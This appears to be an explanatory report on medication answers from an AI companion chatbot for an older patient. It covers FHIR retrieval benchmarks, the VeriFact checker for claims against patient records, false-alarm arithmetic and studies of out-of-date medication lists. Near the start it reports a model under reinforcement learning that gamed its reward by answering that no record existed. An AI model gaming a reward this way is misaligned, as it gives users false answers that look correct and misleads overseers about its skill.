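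Even those need care, because an agent that never found anything would score 100%. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the benchmark by letting it try each question eight times and reinforcing the attempts that a judge marked correct. The model first learned to answer that there was no matching record, because this was the easiest way to earn a reward. As it learned to use the data, it lost some accuracy on the questions with empty answers.

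*PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) was designed to distinguish correct answers reached by luck from those reached by understanding. It used several versions of each invented patient's chart, so that the same claim had evidence for it, against it, both or neither, depending on the version. One claim was that a patient had received a vaccine during the last completed visit. When the chart had neither, the correct label was "insufficient evidence", which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna chose in 49% of 900 cases.

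The researchers then added a truthful hint, that FHIR marks a completed visit as "finished". With the hint, the model found the relevant visit in all 900 cases, up from 661, and its success across all four kinds of chart rose from 41% to 51%. But on the charts with no evidence, correct labels fell to 29%. In 170 of the 226 answers that changed from right to wrong, the model had found the visit only after the hint. Apparently, many of the earlier answers had been correct because the model failed to find the visit.

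Fuller instructions almost completely solved this problem. In a further test on edited records from 74 real hospital patients, the researchers gave the models a complete set of rules for interpreting each status. Luna's correct "insufficient evidence" labels rose from 1 to all 148, and those of a sister model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rose from 0 to all 148. The same rules determined the scores, so the test measures how well the models follow instructions. The claims concerned laboratory tests and procedures, not medicines. Still, a companion's developers write its instructions, so they can add a one-sentence rule that a missing ibuprofen entry means "unknown" instead of "not taking".

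### Newer models and harder tasks

Knorr and colleagues also tested newer models on 424 of the benchmark's questions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 52% correctly and GLM-5, a much larger open model, answered 59%, compared with 47% for o4-mini with the same tools. Their training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 20% to 77%. Stronger general models have appeared since, so a model without special training could probably now score above 59%.

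The 77% result shows that a small model can learn how one hospital arranges its records. That skill may not carry over to a pharmacy that arranges them differently, because the training rewarded the model for learning this server's conventions. Even after training, the model did worse on questions that required following the link from a prescription to its drug. It followed the link correctly only some of the time, which makes it hard for a developer to know when to trust it.

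Margaret wouldn't phrase her questions the way a clinician does. In *FHIRPath-QA*, Frew, Bheda and Tripp (2026) used a language model to reword questions about MIMIC-IV patients in the style of patients and caregivers. None of the older OpenAI models they tested answered more than 42% of questions correctly without further training. When models had to read the fetched records, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 24% with clinical wording to 15% with the rewording, but the other two models' accuracy changed little.

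One example question is how many times "I took" potassium chloride. The models had trouble distinguishing prescriptions from doses a hospital had given. A companion chatbot that made the same mistake could tell a user "you've had two tablets today" when the record only shows that a doctor prescribed two tablets a day.

Lookup tools can also malfunction. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) reports a test of four models on 100 of Lee and colleagues' questions, each under five different tool faults. The best model, GPT-OSS, answered 133 of the 500 combinations correctly. Added instructions raised this to 175 and a protective layer of software raised it to 187, though the difference between 175 and 187 could be due to chance.

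Other benchmarks test whether agents can do a doctor's work in a record system, which involves much more than searching. MedAgentBench (2025) was an early one, with 300 tasks written by clinicians. Most involve a single step, such as finding one laboratory value or placing one order. Its successor, according to *GRASP* (2026), adds safety protocols and decisions that take several steps.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks adapted from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. The average task takes 27 tool calls, and the researchers graded 670 separate steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the tasks, the most of the 12 models tested, and Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 32%.

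Failures to retrieve data made up 12.4% of the failed steps on average, against 50.4% for clinical reasoning. The 12.4% is a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how likely a model is to miss an entry. It may also understate the problem, since missing an entry early can lead to a later failure that looks like poor reasoning.

Two details from Claude Opus 4.6's runs are closer to Margaret's case than the averages are. In one run, it described a patient as not taking a proton-pump inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces stomach acid, although the record listed the proton-pump inhibitor pantoprazole. In another, it asked for up to 20 diagnoses and received 20, but a later search with a higher limit returned 47. The first list did not show that any diagnoses were missing, and a cap on prescriptions could hide apixaban in the same way. GPT-5.5 made about 42 tool calls per task, compared with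 25 for Claude Opus 4.6, and Liu and colleagues think this additional searching helped it stay closer to the record.

### What a ten-line list changes

The 14% score is a poor estimate of how often a companion would miss Margaret's apixaban, because the hospital records in *FHIR-AgentBench* are a hard case. In FHIR form, the average record is about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the researchers limited every model to 32,000 tokens at a time. A home medication list of ten lines, at perhaps 30 tokens a line, would take up 300 tokens, or about 1% of that limit. The benchmark's questions also often ask for counts and dates that matter on a ward, and the models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

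Suppose ordinary software prepares Margaret's medication list every night. It fetches all her prescriptions, follows each link to the drug's name, merges repeat prescriptions and writes one line per drug. The model then doesn't have to choose a type of item, write a search or follow a link. The overnight software could still make the famotidine error, which would then spoil every answer until somebody noticed. But programmers can test that software on records with known contents, which is much easier than predicting what program a language model will write when Margaret asks a question.

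Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, tested the remaining step, reading the list. He gave five open models the prescription histories of 200 invented patients, with the drug names already in place, and asked for all active medicines. The patients had 1 to 16 each, with a median of 5. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, returned a perfect list for 196 patients when it received the data in FHIR's own format. The same model had answered 46% of Lee and colleagues' questions in the best design. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but most of the difficulty in the hospital benchmark clearly comes from something other than reading a list of names.

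Smaller models did worse, which matters for a companion that runs on a home device to keep records private. Mistral 7B found 96% of active drugs for patients with one active drug, but only 24% for patients with 11. Across all the models, leaving out a drug was more common than inventing one. The drugs they most often omitted included metoprolol, which Margaret takes, and clopidogrel, which raises the risk of bleeding.

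Changing the layout from raw FHIR data to short sentences, with active drugs first, also raised Mistral 7B's recall from 67% to 90%. Pator counted only exact matches of drug names, so some apparent omissions were differences in spelling. But invented records are tidier than real ones. He also told the models to exclude drugs on hold, so leaving out Margaret's paused apixaban would have counted as correct.

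A chatbot that reads the medication list correctly still has to look up whether the drugs interact, and the list won't include Advil that someone keeps at home if nobody reported it.

To answer a question about today's tablets, the companion has to find this morning's entries in Margaret's dose log. If she takes at least four tablets a day, the log gains more than 1,400 entries a year. Frew and colleagues found that in some of their trained models, up to 30% of the errors were searches that were right except for the date. In a dose log, a date filter that is off by a day could miss this morning's apixaban or count yesterday's dose as today's.

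## Tests of automatic checks against the record

A language model can have the right line of Margaret's medication list in its input and still misstate it, for example by turning "1 tablet twice a day" into "one tablet each morning". A checker should catch such errors before she hears them. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker built at Stanford and tested on summaries of hospital stays. A companion could check its much shorter answers the same way.

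### From a draft to a set of labels

First, a language model splits the draft into short claims that each state one fact. VeriFact then searches the patient's record for entries relevant to each claim, by meaning and by shared words. Matching words helps with rare terms like "apixaban". Another copy of the language model reads each claim alongside up to 50 of these entries and gives it a label and a reason. "Supported" means the record fully backs the claim. "Not supported" covers claims that the record contradicts or only partly backs, and "not addressed" means the record doesn't mention the matter.

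The answer that tells Margaret to avoid ibuprofen, keep taking her apixaban and let the companion ring Ruth would come apart like this:

| Part of the draft | What her record contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Margaret takes apixaban | Active prescription, packet handed out on 20 September | Supported |
| Apixaban is a blood thinner | Nothing | Not addressed |
| Apixaban and ibuprofen together can cause serious bleeding | Nothing | Not addressed |
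| Her care plan has acetaminophen for her knee | Care plan entry for knee pain | Supported |
| "Please don't take ibuprofen", "Keep taking your apixaban", "Shall I ring Ruth?" | No claim to look up | None |

The two claims that Margaret's record doesn't address are the reason for the warning. If the checker removed every claim her record doesn't support, she would hear that she takes apixaban and has acetaminophen in her care plan, but not why she should not take the ibuprofen. A companion's checker therefore needs the drug reference as a second source.

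The last row is a bigger problem because instructions and questions are neither true nor false, so neither VeriFact nor a clinician can label them. When Chung and colleagues cut doctors' summaries into sentences, 19.8% of the pieces had a fault of this kind or were too vague or incomplete to judge. This fell to 0.4% when a language model reworded the text as claims. But in a companion's answer, the instruction is what Margaret acts on. "Go ahead and have one with your tea" makes no statement about her record, so a claim-by-claim checker has nothing to mark as wrong. Developers could treat every "take", "don't take" or "stop" as a claim that her record and the interaction table permit that action, and check that claim.

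Splitting can also create errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said they had found no heart or lung problem and no infection around the eyes. The model turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which that test cannot detect. Similarly, "You take apixaban and metoprolol for your heart and blood pressure" could be wrongly split to produce "Margaret takes apixaban for her blood pressure".

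### Release, rewrite or withhold

The companion can speak an answer if every claim passes, and can rewrite or withhold it if one fails. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a rewriting loop for a system that answers from medical texts instead of personal records. A model marks each fact in its draft as true or false using newly retrieved passages, then rewrites the false ones and checks them again, for at most three rounds. It then writes a full answer that includes the corrected facts.

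A companion would need two changes to this loop. After three rounds, the model writes its final answer even if a fact still fails the check. A companion should instead fall back on a fixed sentence and a phone call. The model also rewrites its answer after the last check, and it could easily drop a "don't" or round a dose when turning five corrected facts into friendly speech. The checker should therefore read the exact words that Margaret will hear.

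The choice should also depend on the label. The companion shouldn't make a claim that the record contradicts. If the record doesn't mention the claim, it may be general drug knowledge, which the companion can look up, or something Margaret has just reported, which it can ask about. VeriFact is poor at telling these labels apart and tends to choose "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed". In one printed example, it labels a history of heart muscle disease "not supported" because the record doesn't mention it, which is the definition of "not addressed". In the configuration that Chung and colleagues examined most closely, it never used "not addressed" for a sentence from a model-written summary.

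### A model as judge compared with exact rules

Software can compare drugs, doses and times without a language model. Suppose a chatbot drafts a reply telling Margaret to take one 5 mg apixaban tablet each morning. The software extracts the drug, strength and frequency and compares them with her prescription. The drug and strength match, but "once a day" doesn't match the prescribed "twice a day", so the rule will block the draft every time. A language model might also block it, or might allow it because one of her two daily tablets is a morning tablet.

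Rules can also mishandle differences in wording. If the prescription is one tablet twice a day, "two tablets a day" gives the right total, but a person who hears it could take both at breakfast. A rule that compares daily totals would allow that answer, while a rule that compares wording would block "one with breakfast and one with supper", which is fine. The checker also has to extract the drug, dose and time from the draft. One way to avoid that step is to have the model fill them in as separate fields, check those, and use a template to turn them into speech.

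*DOSSIER Fact Checking in Electronic Health Records While Preserving Patient Privacy* combines the two approaches. The system picks out the medical terms in a claim, and a language model uses them to write a database query, which runs on the patient's record. The model never receives the record, and a doctor can look at the rows the query returns. A separate store of general medical knowledge covers facts such as "apixaban is a blood thinner". Keeping the record from the model would protect a companion user's privacy less than it seems to, because a claim such as "Margaret takes apixaban" already reveals part of her record.

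A query can also fail without reporting an error, as the famotidine search did. If the draft says that Margaret takes a drug, an empty result makes the checker block a true statement, which is annoying but fairly safe. But if the draft wrongly says she takes no blood thinner, an empty result seems to confirm it. A checker that uses the same search as the companion will make the same mistake and approve the false statement.

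A model judge works better than fixed rules for claims that need interpretation. VeriFact caught a summary that gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting a patient on a breathing tube, when nurses had recorded that the tube was for a procedure. Both events were in the record and only the link between them was wrong, an error that a rule for checking drugs and doses would miss.

But the same judge can change its verdict when the same facts are put in a different order. In an example from the paper's appendix, the claim was that a man's confusion came from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of his methadone. The record had seven relevant facts, including that doctors had blamed an infection and that a nurse had noted he took the wrong pill. With the facts sorted by relevance, the judge returned "not supported" and cited the infection. With the facts in date order, which put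 the nurse's note last, its verdict was "supported", even though the note shows only that he took the Ambien, not that it confused him.

For a home medication list, rules should handle all checks of drug, dose and time, and a model should check only what the rules can't parse. If their results conflict, the companion should withhold the answer.

### How well VeriFact agreed with clinicians

Chung and colleagues took 100 patients from MIMIC-III, an older hospital database related to the one used for *FHIR-AgentBench*. The patients, whose average age was 65, had all been in hospital, mostly with notes from intensive care. Each had two summaries of the same stay, one by a doctor and one by Llama 3.1 70B, which VeriFact also uses to split text into statements and judge them. The summaries gave 13,290 statements, some whole sentences and others single claims. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung,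 Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) reports 13,070 statements in the final dataset.

Three clinicians labelled each statement by searching the patient's notes. This took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. The majority vote became the reference label. When all three disagreed, two more physicians reviewed the statement, and a third broke any ties.

VeriFact seems about as good as a clinician at checking model-written summaries. It gave the reference label to 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. The abstract suggests that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but it compares VeriFact's result on sentences with the clinicians' result on claims. On claims alone, VeriFact's lead is 0.3 percentage points. VeriFact also had an easier target, because it was compared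 with a majority vote and the clinicians with one another. A majority vote smooths out individual slips, so most clinicians would agree with it more than with one colleague, not least because their own vote counts in it.

A journal version followed in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* reports that this version raises the agreement to 93.2%. The published data cover nine judge models, all open models from 2024 and 2025, so a current model might do better.

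None of these percentages says how many false claims got through. Suppose 90% of the statements in the model-written summaries were really supported. A checker that approved everything would then reach 90% agreement without catching a single error. Chung and colleagues also give Gwet's AC1, a measure that corrects for chance:

$$AC_1=\frac{p_a-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=2\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $p_a$ is the agreement and $\pi$ is the average share of "supported" labels given by the two sides. This formula is for two labels, so "not supported" and "not addressed" are merged. The checker that approves everything has $p_a=0.90$ and $\pi=0.95$, so its AC1 is 0.89. VeriFact's best score on single claims was 0.88. VeriFact certainly did more than approve everything, but neither number is enough to prove it.

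The reference labels are also least reliable for the statements a checker most needs to catch. When at least one clinician had chosen "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed on only 31% to 34% of statements. This is partly due to how agreement is counted, since only one pair in three (33%) agrees when two clinicians choose "supported" and the third objects. The figure therefore suggests that "not supported" usually came from one clinician and that all three rarely chose it. Sometimes the one who objected will have found a note the others missed, and the majority vote will then have recorded a real error as supported.

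VeriFact did worse on the doctors' own summaries, with 64.9% agreement on single claims, or 79.2% with the two negative labels merged. The doctors had drawn on ward notes and bedside conversations that the database lacks, so many true statements had no support in it. The same will happen when a companion's answer uses something that Margaret or Ruth said that morning.

Agreement depended most on how many facts the judge could read. For single claims in the model-written summaries, it rose from 71% with five facts per claim to 89% with 50, and was still rising. A true claim can therefore look false when the judge isn't shown the entry that supports it. Giving the judge the whole record avoids this if the record is short enough, as Margaret's medication list is.

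### Omissions, wrong records and dates

VeriFact checks only what the text contains. If the companion's draft left out "Keep taking your apixaban as usual", every remaining claim would still pass. "Your care plan has acetaminophen for your knee" would also pass if the draft omitted the limit of 3 g a day.

In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians decide in advance which key facts a hospital summary must contain, and several language models vote on whether each one is there. The vote matched the majority of seven physicians with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 81%, compared with 67% for a single expert. For a companion chatbot, a pharmacist could write the key facts once for each type of question, since a clinician can't choose them before every chat. For example, an answer about painkillers for anyone on a blood thinner would have to contain the warning, the instruction to keep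 taking the blood thinner and the name of someone to ask.

VeriFact also treats the record as the truth. Chung and colleagues point out that a mistake can stay in older notes after a doctor has corrected it, and that VeriFact can still retrieve it as evidence. Suppose Margaret's doctor stopped her apixaban last week and nobody updated her medication list. A checker that treats the list as the truth will pass a draft that says she still takes it. If Margaret objects and the companion's next draft correctly says that the doctor stopped it, the checker will block that draft.

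A model used as a judge might detect an error in a record, but there is little reason to rely on it. Pennic (2026), in *Mount Sinai Study*, reports that nine language models, tested with over a million prompts, frequently repeated false medical claims, including some in clinical notes.

The third limit concerns dates. Chung and colleagues conclude that the judge was insensitive to the order and timing of facts, because sorting them by date or by relevance made little difference to the best results. That holds for whole sentences, where the three formats scored between 92.1% and 92.7%. It is less clear for single claims, where dated facts in order scored 88.8% and facts sorted by relevance scored 86.0%. Individual verdicts can also change when the average barely does, as the one about the Ambien did.

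If the judge gives an entry from February the same weight as one from last week, it may accept "Margaret takes apixaban" based on the original prescription and miss a later note that stopped it. Ordinary software can prevent this by processing the dates first. It can drop stopped prescriptions, mark paused ones, and work out from the last packet whether she should still have tablets. The judge then compares the draft only with the current state of her medication.

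### Checks on answers written for patients

The hospital summaries in these tests are written for doctors. Checks on medication answers for patients tend to be simpler and to ignore the patient's record. *Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language model chatbot* (Elangovan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes Med-Pal, a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A filter scans both the question and the draft answer for banned phrases and topics, such as "recreational use" or buying drugs online without a prescription. It would pass the answer "Yes, you can take ibuprofen for your knee" even if the patient's record showed that ibuprofen was unsafe for them.

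Med-Pal's evaluation shows why a companion should check every answer, even when a question is repeated. A pharmacist rated how consistent the answers were when someone asked the same question several times. The model that became Med-Pal got full marks for consistency on only 26% of questions.

*Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (2026) considers a patient who checks a language model's answer herself by asking the model to rate it from "false" to "true" and then to look for contradictions. This method requires a user who suspects an error and can write a careful prompt. The method also compares the answer with general sources, which don't list Margaret's apixaban.

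The errors these checks have to catch can be common. Reis, Albergaria and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, asked 62 Brazilian doctors, nurses and dentists to prescribe for invented patients and then rate the instructions a model wrote for those patients. The clinicians judged that 15 of 66 instructions from ChatGPT-4.0 (22.7%) would lead the patient to use the medicine incorrectly. For a small Llama model, the count was 19 of 66, with or without the official patient leaflets. These models are old and the raters' scores varied widely, so 22.7% is best treated as a high estimate for a weak system.

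### What a checker does to 1,000 answers

Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that a checker stops, and specificity is the share of good answers that it lets through. If a fraction $e$ of 1,000 answers is wrong, a checker with sensitivity $s$ and specificity $t$ gives:

$$\text{caught}=1000\,e\,s,\quad \text{missed}=1000\,e\,(1-s),\quad \text{good but blocked}=1000\,(1-e)(1-t)$$

The table below assumes a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. These are illustrative round numbers, not VeriFact's results. The last row uses the error rate from Reis and colleagues.

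| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Good answers blocked | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| 227 | 182 | 45 | 77 | 70% |

As the companion gives fewer wrong answers, a larger share of its checker's alarms are false. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the checker blocks 40 of them but also blocks 95 good answers. Raising its specificity to 99% would reduce the number of good answers blocked to about 10.

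A specificity of 90% per answer is also harder to reach than it sounds, because a false alarm on any claim blocks the whole answer. If each answer has five claims and the checker wrongly flags 2% of true claims, independently of each other, it lets through $0.98^5$, or 90%, of good answers. If it wrongly flags 5%, it lets through only 77%. Short answers with fewer claims are less likely to be wrongly blocked.

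The sensitivity in the table applies only to errors that conflict with the record. Suppose 20 of the 50 wrong answers repeat out-of-date entries in the record. The checker passes all 20 and catches 24 of the other 30, so it misses 26 in total instead of 10.

### False alarms and delay in a spoken conversation

If the checker stops a hospital summary by mistake, a doctor can read the flagged sentence and overrule it. Margaret can't, because she hears only what the companion says instead of the blocked answer, so that replacement matters as much as the checker. "Sorry, I can't help with that" would be a bad choice, since the blocked answer might be the warning about ibuprofen. "Please don't take anything new yet, and let's ring Ruth" is safe whether or not the checker was right. It says "new" because the reply must not put her off her regular medicines.

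Ruth then has to deal with the false alarms. At three medication questions a day, 1,000 answers take about eleven months. In the middle row of the table, the checker would send 135 of those answers to her, or nearly three a week, and two of those three calls would be about an answer that was fine. She may well put up with that for a while and then stop picking up, so she would miss the real alarms too.

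Every check also takes time, and if the checker has to read the whole draft, the companion can't start speaking until the draft is finished and checked. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as judges in health care, cites a test in which a model took 22 seconds to evaluate a summary of patient records and physicians took about ten minutes. That would save a hospital a lot of time, but 22 seconds of silence in a kitchen is long enough for Margaret to repeat the question, wander off or open the bathroom cabinet. Checking a five-sentence answer should take less time than checking a hospital summary, and the software can send all its claims to the judge at once, but a pause of even a few seconds in a conversation can feel like a fault.

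Ordinary software can compare a drug code and a dose in a tiny fraction of a second, which is another reason to leave those checks to rules. For a question like Margaret's, the companion could speak the fixed warning as soon as the rules have passed it: "Please don't take ibuprofen for now. Keep taking your apixaban." The slower judge could check the part about acetaminophen and the care plan while she listens. The warning should come first because she might leave the room before the answer ends.

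## Studies of how often medication lists and care plans are wrong or out of date

VeriFact treats the patient's record as true, and a companion's checker would do the same with Margaret's medication list. If the list is wrong, a false answer can pass every check. Researchers in several countries have measured how often such lists are wrong, in studies that did not involve AI. They count discrepancies, which are differences in drug, dose or frequency between two sources on the same person's medicines.

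### Three lists for the same person

*Discrepancies in prescribed medications as reported by patients* (Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues, 2026) covers 751 people in the Netherlands aged 60 or over who took at least five prescribed medicines long term. A nurse visited each person at home and wrote down what they reported taking, without consulting the doctor's list or making suggestions. The researchers then compared the nurse's list with those held by the person's GP and pharmacist.

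The lists disagreed on at least one medicine for 71.9% of patients, and on 21.8% of the 5,989 medicines. A difference in name, dose or frequency counted as a disagreement for medicines with a set dose, but only a difference in name counted for medicines taken as needed, because a varying dose is not necessarily an error. A list that allows two as-needed painkillers a day would therefore count as a match even if the patient takes six.

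Differences in dose made up 34% of the discrepancies. In another 32%, only the patient mentioned the medicine. The medicine was missing from the GP's list in 20% and from the pharmacist's in 14%. These categories add up to 100%, and none covers a drug that stayed on a list after the patient stopped taking it. The 21.8% therefore seems to leave out one of the most common kinds of outdated entry.

The medicines that only the patient mentioned, about 7% of the total, are the most worrying for a companion chatbot because it would miss them even if it read both professional lists perfectly.

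If every medicine had the same 21.8% chance of a discrepancy, independently of the others, the share of people with at least one among eight medicines would be

$$1-(1-0.218)^8\approx 0.86$$

The observed 71.9% is lower than 86% partly because not everyone took eight medicines. The expected chance of at least one discrepancy is 63% for someone with four medicines and 95% for someone with twelve, so short lists lower the average more than long lists raise it. A rough allowance for this brings 86% down to about 83%. The rest of the gap suggests that discrepancies cluster in the same people. A single hospital stay can change three drugs, and some people adjust several doses without telling anyone. The 526 patients with a discrepancy had an average of about 2.5 each.

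Each additional medicine raised the odds of a discrepancy by 45%, while age, sex and education had no clear effect. Discrepancies affected 15% of heart and blood pressure drugs but 44% of painkillers. People in residential care homes had less than half the odds of people living alone, though that analysis included only 33 care home residents and the result barely reached statistical significance. Bosch-Lenders and colleagues suggest that pharmacies' pre-sorted packs of doses may explain the lower odds. But *Medication Discrepancies in Discharge Summaries and Associated Risk Factors for Elderly Patients* reports more discrepancies among people who received such packs, at least in hospital discharge summaries.

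Margaret takes three drugs every day. Medicines taken daily had a discrepancy rate of 14.8%. If errors were independent, 38% of people taking three of them would have at least one discrepancy. This is only a rough guide to her risk, because the study excluded anyone whose GP judged them unable to make their own decisions, and its data date from 2010 to 2012. Bosch-Lenders and colleagues doubt that much has improved since, because the Netherlands is still developing a shared system for prescribing and dispensing.

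### Electronic lists compared with actual use

A pharmacist at a hospital emergency department in Salamanca, Spain, used medical histories and interviews with patients or their carers to check the national electronic prescription list against what patients actually used. *Discrepancies in Electronic Medical Prescriptions Found in a Hospital Emergency Department* (García González, Teixeira-da-Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two matched for only 35.5% of 1,131 patients. About two-thirds of the patients were over 75, and all had several illnesses, several medicines or both. The pharmacist worked only on weekday mornings.

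This study did count leftover entries, meaning drugs on the list that the patient wasn't taking. They made up 35% of the discrepancies, and drugs missing from the list made up 21%. Most of the others were differences in dose, frequency or route. Nearly one in five of these involved a drug the doctor had prescribed for regular use but the patient took only when needed.

A companion that relies on pharmacy data would face similar problems. In *Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden*, interviewers went through the printed pharmacy list with 327 customers in 2020 and 2021. Of the 2,567 prescriptions, 10% were no longer current, 9% were duplicates and 3% had the wrong dose. About a third of the customers took at least one prescription medicine that wasn't on the list.

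*Medication Discrepancies in Community Pharmacies in Switzerland* reports at least one discrepancy for 83% of 116 patients, but some were harmless choices, such as taking a tablet at a different time of day. *Implementation of a shared medication list in primary care* cites a systematic review in which 11% to 59% of the discrepancies at hospital admission were clinically important. Because that range is so wide, the number of wrong entries gives little idea of how many would lead to a harmful answer. The harm also depends on the question. If a user asks whether they can take ibuprofen, a missing blood thinner would change the answer, but an outdated ointment would not.

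### Lists of people with dementia

Researchers who rely on interviews often leave out people with dementia. In *The Introduction of a Full Medication Review Process in a Local Hospital*, pharmacists considered 261 patients admitted to a geriatric ward and excluded 94 because of cognitive impairment.

*Drug-related problems and medication reviews among old people with dementia* (Pfister, Jonsson and Gustafsson, 2017) covers 212 hospital patients in northern Sweden with dementia or cognitive impairment. Their average age was 83, and most lived at home. Pharmacists found 26 errors in which the hospital's medication chart at admission differed from what the patient was taking. Eleven were wrong doses or times, and eight were missing drugs.

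That is at most one patient in eight, far fewer than in the Dutch or Spanish studies, but lists for people with dementia aren't necessarily more accurate. The pharmacists worked from records and did not talk to the patients about their medicines, so they could easily miss a drug that no record listed. They also reported only problems they considered clinically relevant.

The drugs missing from charts included ibuprofen and aspirin, both of which add to the bleeding risk of someone on a blood thinner. Two other patients were taking warfarin but had mistakenly been kept on the aspirin or clopidogrel it should have replaced. A medication list that accurately showed both drugs would still contain the prescribing error, and a companion that read it correctly could reassure the patient that they should take both.

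Family members often know about changes before they are recorded. According to *Tools to evaluate medication management for caregivers of people living with dementia*, about 54% of caregivers help manage the person's medicines, rising to 90% in the later stages of dementia. But clinicians don't always tell families about changes. In *Evaluation of Carer Strain and Carer Coping with Medications*, carers still said they needed information about medicines three months after the person left hospital.

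### What makes entries go stale

Several of a patient's medicines can change on the day they leave hospital. *Unintentional medication discrepancies at care transitions* covers critically ill older adults, who were much sicker than Margaret. Of these patients, 35% had an unintended discrepancy when they entered hospital and 49% had one when they left. Across the whole stay, 96% of the discrepancies were omissions, and drugs that prevent blood clots were among the most affected.

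**Stopped drugs** cause the opposite problem, because after a doctor stops a drug in the clinic's record, the pharmacy's separate software may keep the prescription open until someone cancels it. CancelRx is an electronic message that the clinic's software sends to the pharmacy to cancel a prescription, along the same route as a new one.

Pitts, Olson and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmacy e-Prescription Dispensing Before and After CancelRx Implementation*, studied 53,298 stopped prescriptions in one US health system. Before the system introduced CancelRx messages, which notify a pharmacy when a doctor stops a prescription, its pharmacies sold 8.0% of the stopped drugs within six months. Afterwards, they sold 1.4%. The patients' average age was about 51, and all the pharmacies belonged to the health system.

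*Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* (Watterson, Stone and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the discontinuation of a prescription reached the pharmacy's software within 72 hours at a Wisconsin health system. CancelRx raised that share by about 59 percentage points for non-controlled drugs and 72 points for controlled drugs such as opioids. For controlled drugs, the average delay fell from about 27 hours to the same day.

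Cancellation messages aren't always sent or automatically matched to the right prescription. *Ambulatory Medication Change Workflows' Effect on Communication to Pharmacies* describes tests of five ways for a doctor to record a change in a US record system. One option, "taking differently", sent neither a cancellation nor a new prescription to any pharmacy. If Margaret's doctor used it to record a lower dose of metoprolol, the pharmacy would still have the old dose. For *CancelRx implementation*, observers watched pharmacists handle 48 cancellation messages. Pharmacists had to match four by hand, which they said happened when a prescription had moved to another pharmacy or was more than five years old. Pitts, Yang and Woodroof (2022), in *The impact of electronic communication of medication discontinuation (CancelRx) on medication safety*, also found unintended cancellations, which could remove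 a drug that the patient still needs.

These studies suggest that dispensing records are a less reliable check for a companion than they might seem. A recent packet of apixaban in Margaret's dispensing record seems to confirm that she should be taking it, but the pharmacy could have dispensed it after her doctor stopped the drug if it never received the cancellation. "Keep taking your apixaban as usual" would then be harmful advice, even though the prescription and the packet both appear to support it.

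**Several prescribers** can each hold a different version of a patient's medication list or care plan. *Issues with the Swedish e-prescribing system* describes incident reports in which separate systems held different medication lists for the same patient because they couldn't communicate. Watterson and colleagues warn that a doctor covering for a colleague may not know the colleague's plan, and so may renew a drug the colleague meant to stop or continue a dose the colleague was gradually reducing.

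Records often miss over-the-counter drugs, and 61% of patients in the Dutch study took at least one. Only nine of the 751 patients reported taking an over-the-counter anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen, so omissions of these painkillers may be uncommon, but they matter most for someone on a blood thinner.

**Delayed data feeds** add to all of these. US pharmacies report controlled drugs to state monitoring databases every 24 hours, and Watterson and colleagues explain that a patient can fill two prescriptions on the same day before the database shows the first. A companion adds another delay if it works from a copy. Suppose the source list takes $L$ days to include a change, the companion copies that list every $R$ days, and Margaret's medicines change $n$ times a year. On average, each change takes $L+R/2$ days to reach the companion. If these delays don't overlap, the copy is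 out of date for this share of the year:

$$\text{share out of date}=\frac{n\,(L+R/2)}{365}$$

If a record changes four times a year and its source takes a week to reflect each change, a weekly copy is out of date about 12% of the time and a nightly copy about 8%. If the source took only one day, the nightly copy would be out of date less than 2% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but copying more often achieves little when the source is slow. Outdated copies probably affect a larger share of questions than of days, because people have more questions when they have just come home with new tablets.

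### Care plans

None of these studies compared care plans with the care people were receiving, so they give no figure for care plans comparable to the 21.8%. On average, a plan reviewed once a year was last reviewed six months ago, but the timing of the review matters less than whether anything has changed since.

Margaret's plan allows up to 3 g of acetaminophen a day, but a new liver problem could make that limit too high. Pfister and colleagues found one patient whose acetaminophen dose was too high for their liver function and two whose doses were over the daily maximum. The plan also names Ruth as the person to ask about medicines, which won't help if she goes abroad for a month.

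Frequent reviews of a plan are possible but take a lot of work. In *Intervention for a correct medication list and medication use in older adults* (Al Musawi, Hellström and colleagues, 2024), a Swedish pharmacist offered each participant a consultation at least once a month and updated their personal medication plan each time. The researchers asked 87 people to take part, and 12 completed the study.

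### A new tablet and an old copy

Suppose the companion last copied Margaret's medication list on 28 September 2026, and a hospital started her on apixaban when she went home on 30 September. On 5 October, she asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her knee.

| Step | What the companion does | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the speaker | Recognises Margaret | Correct |
| Fetch her medicines | Retrieves donepezil and metoprolol, the only drugs in its copy | Complete |
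| Look up interactions | Finds the caution about donepezil and stomach bleeding, but has no blood thinner to compare with ibuprofen | No reason to forbid it |
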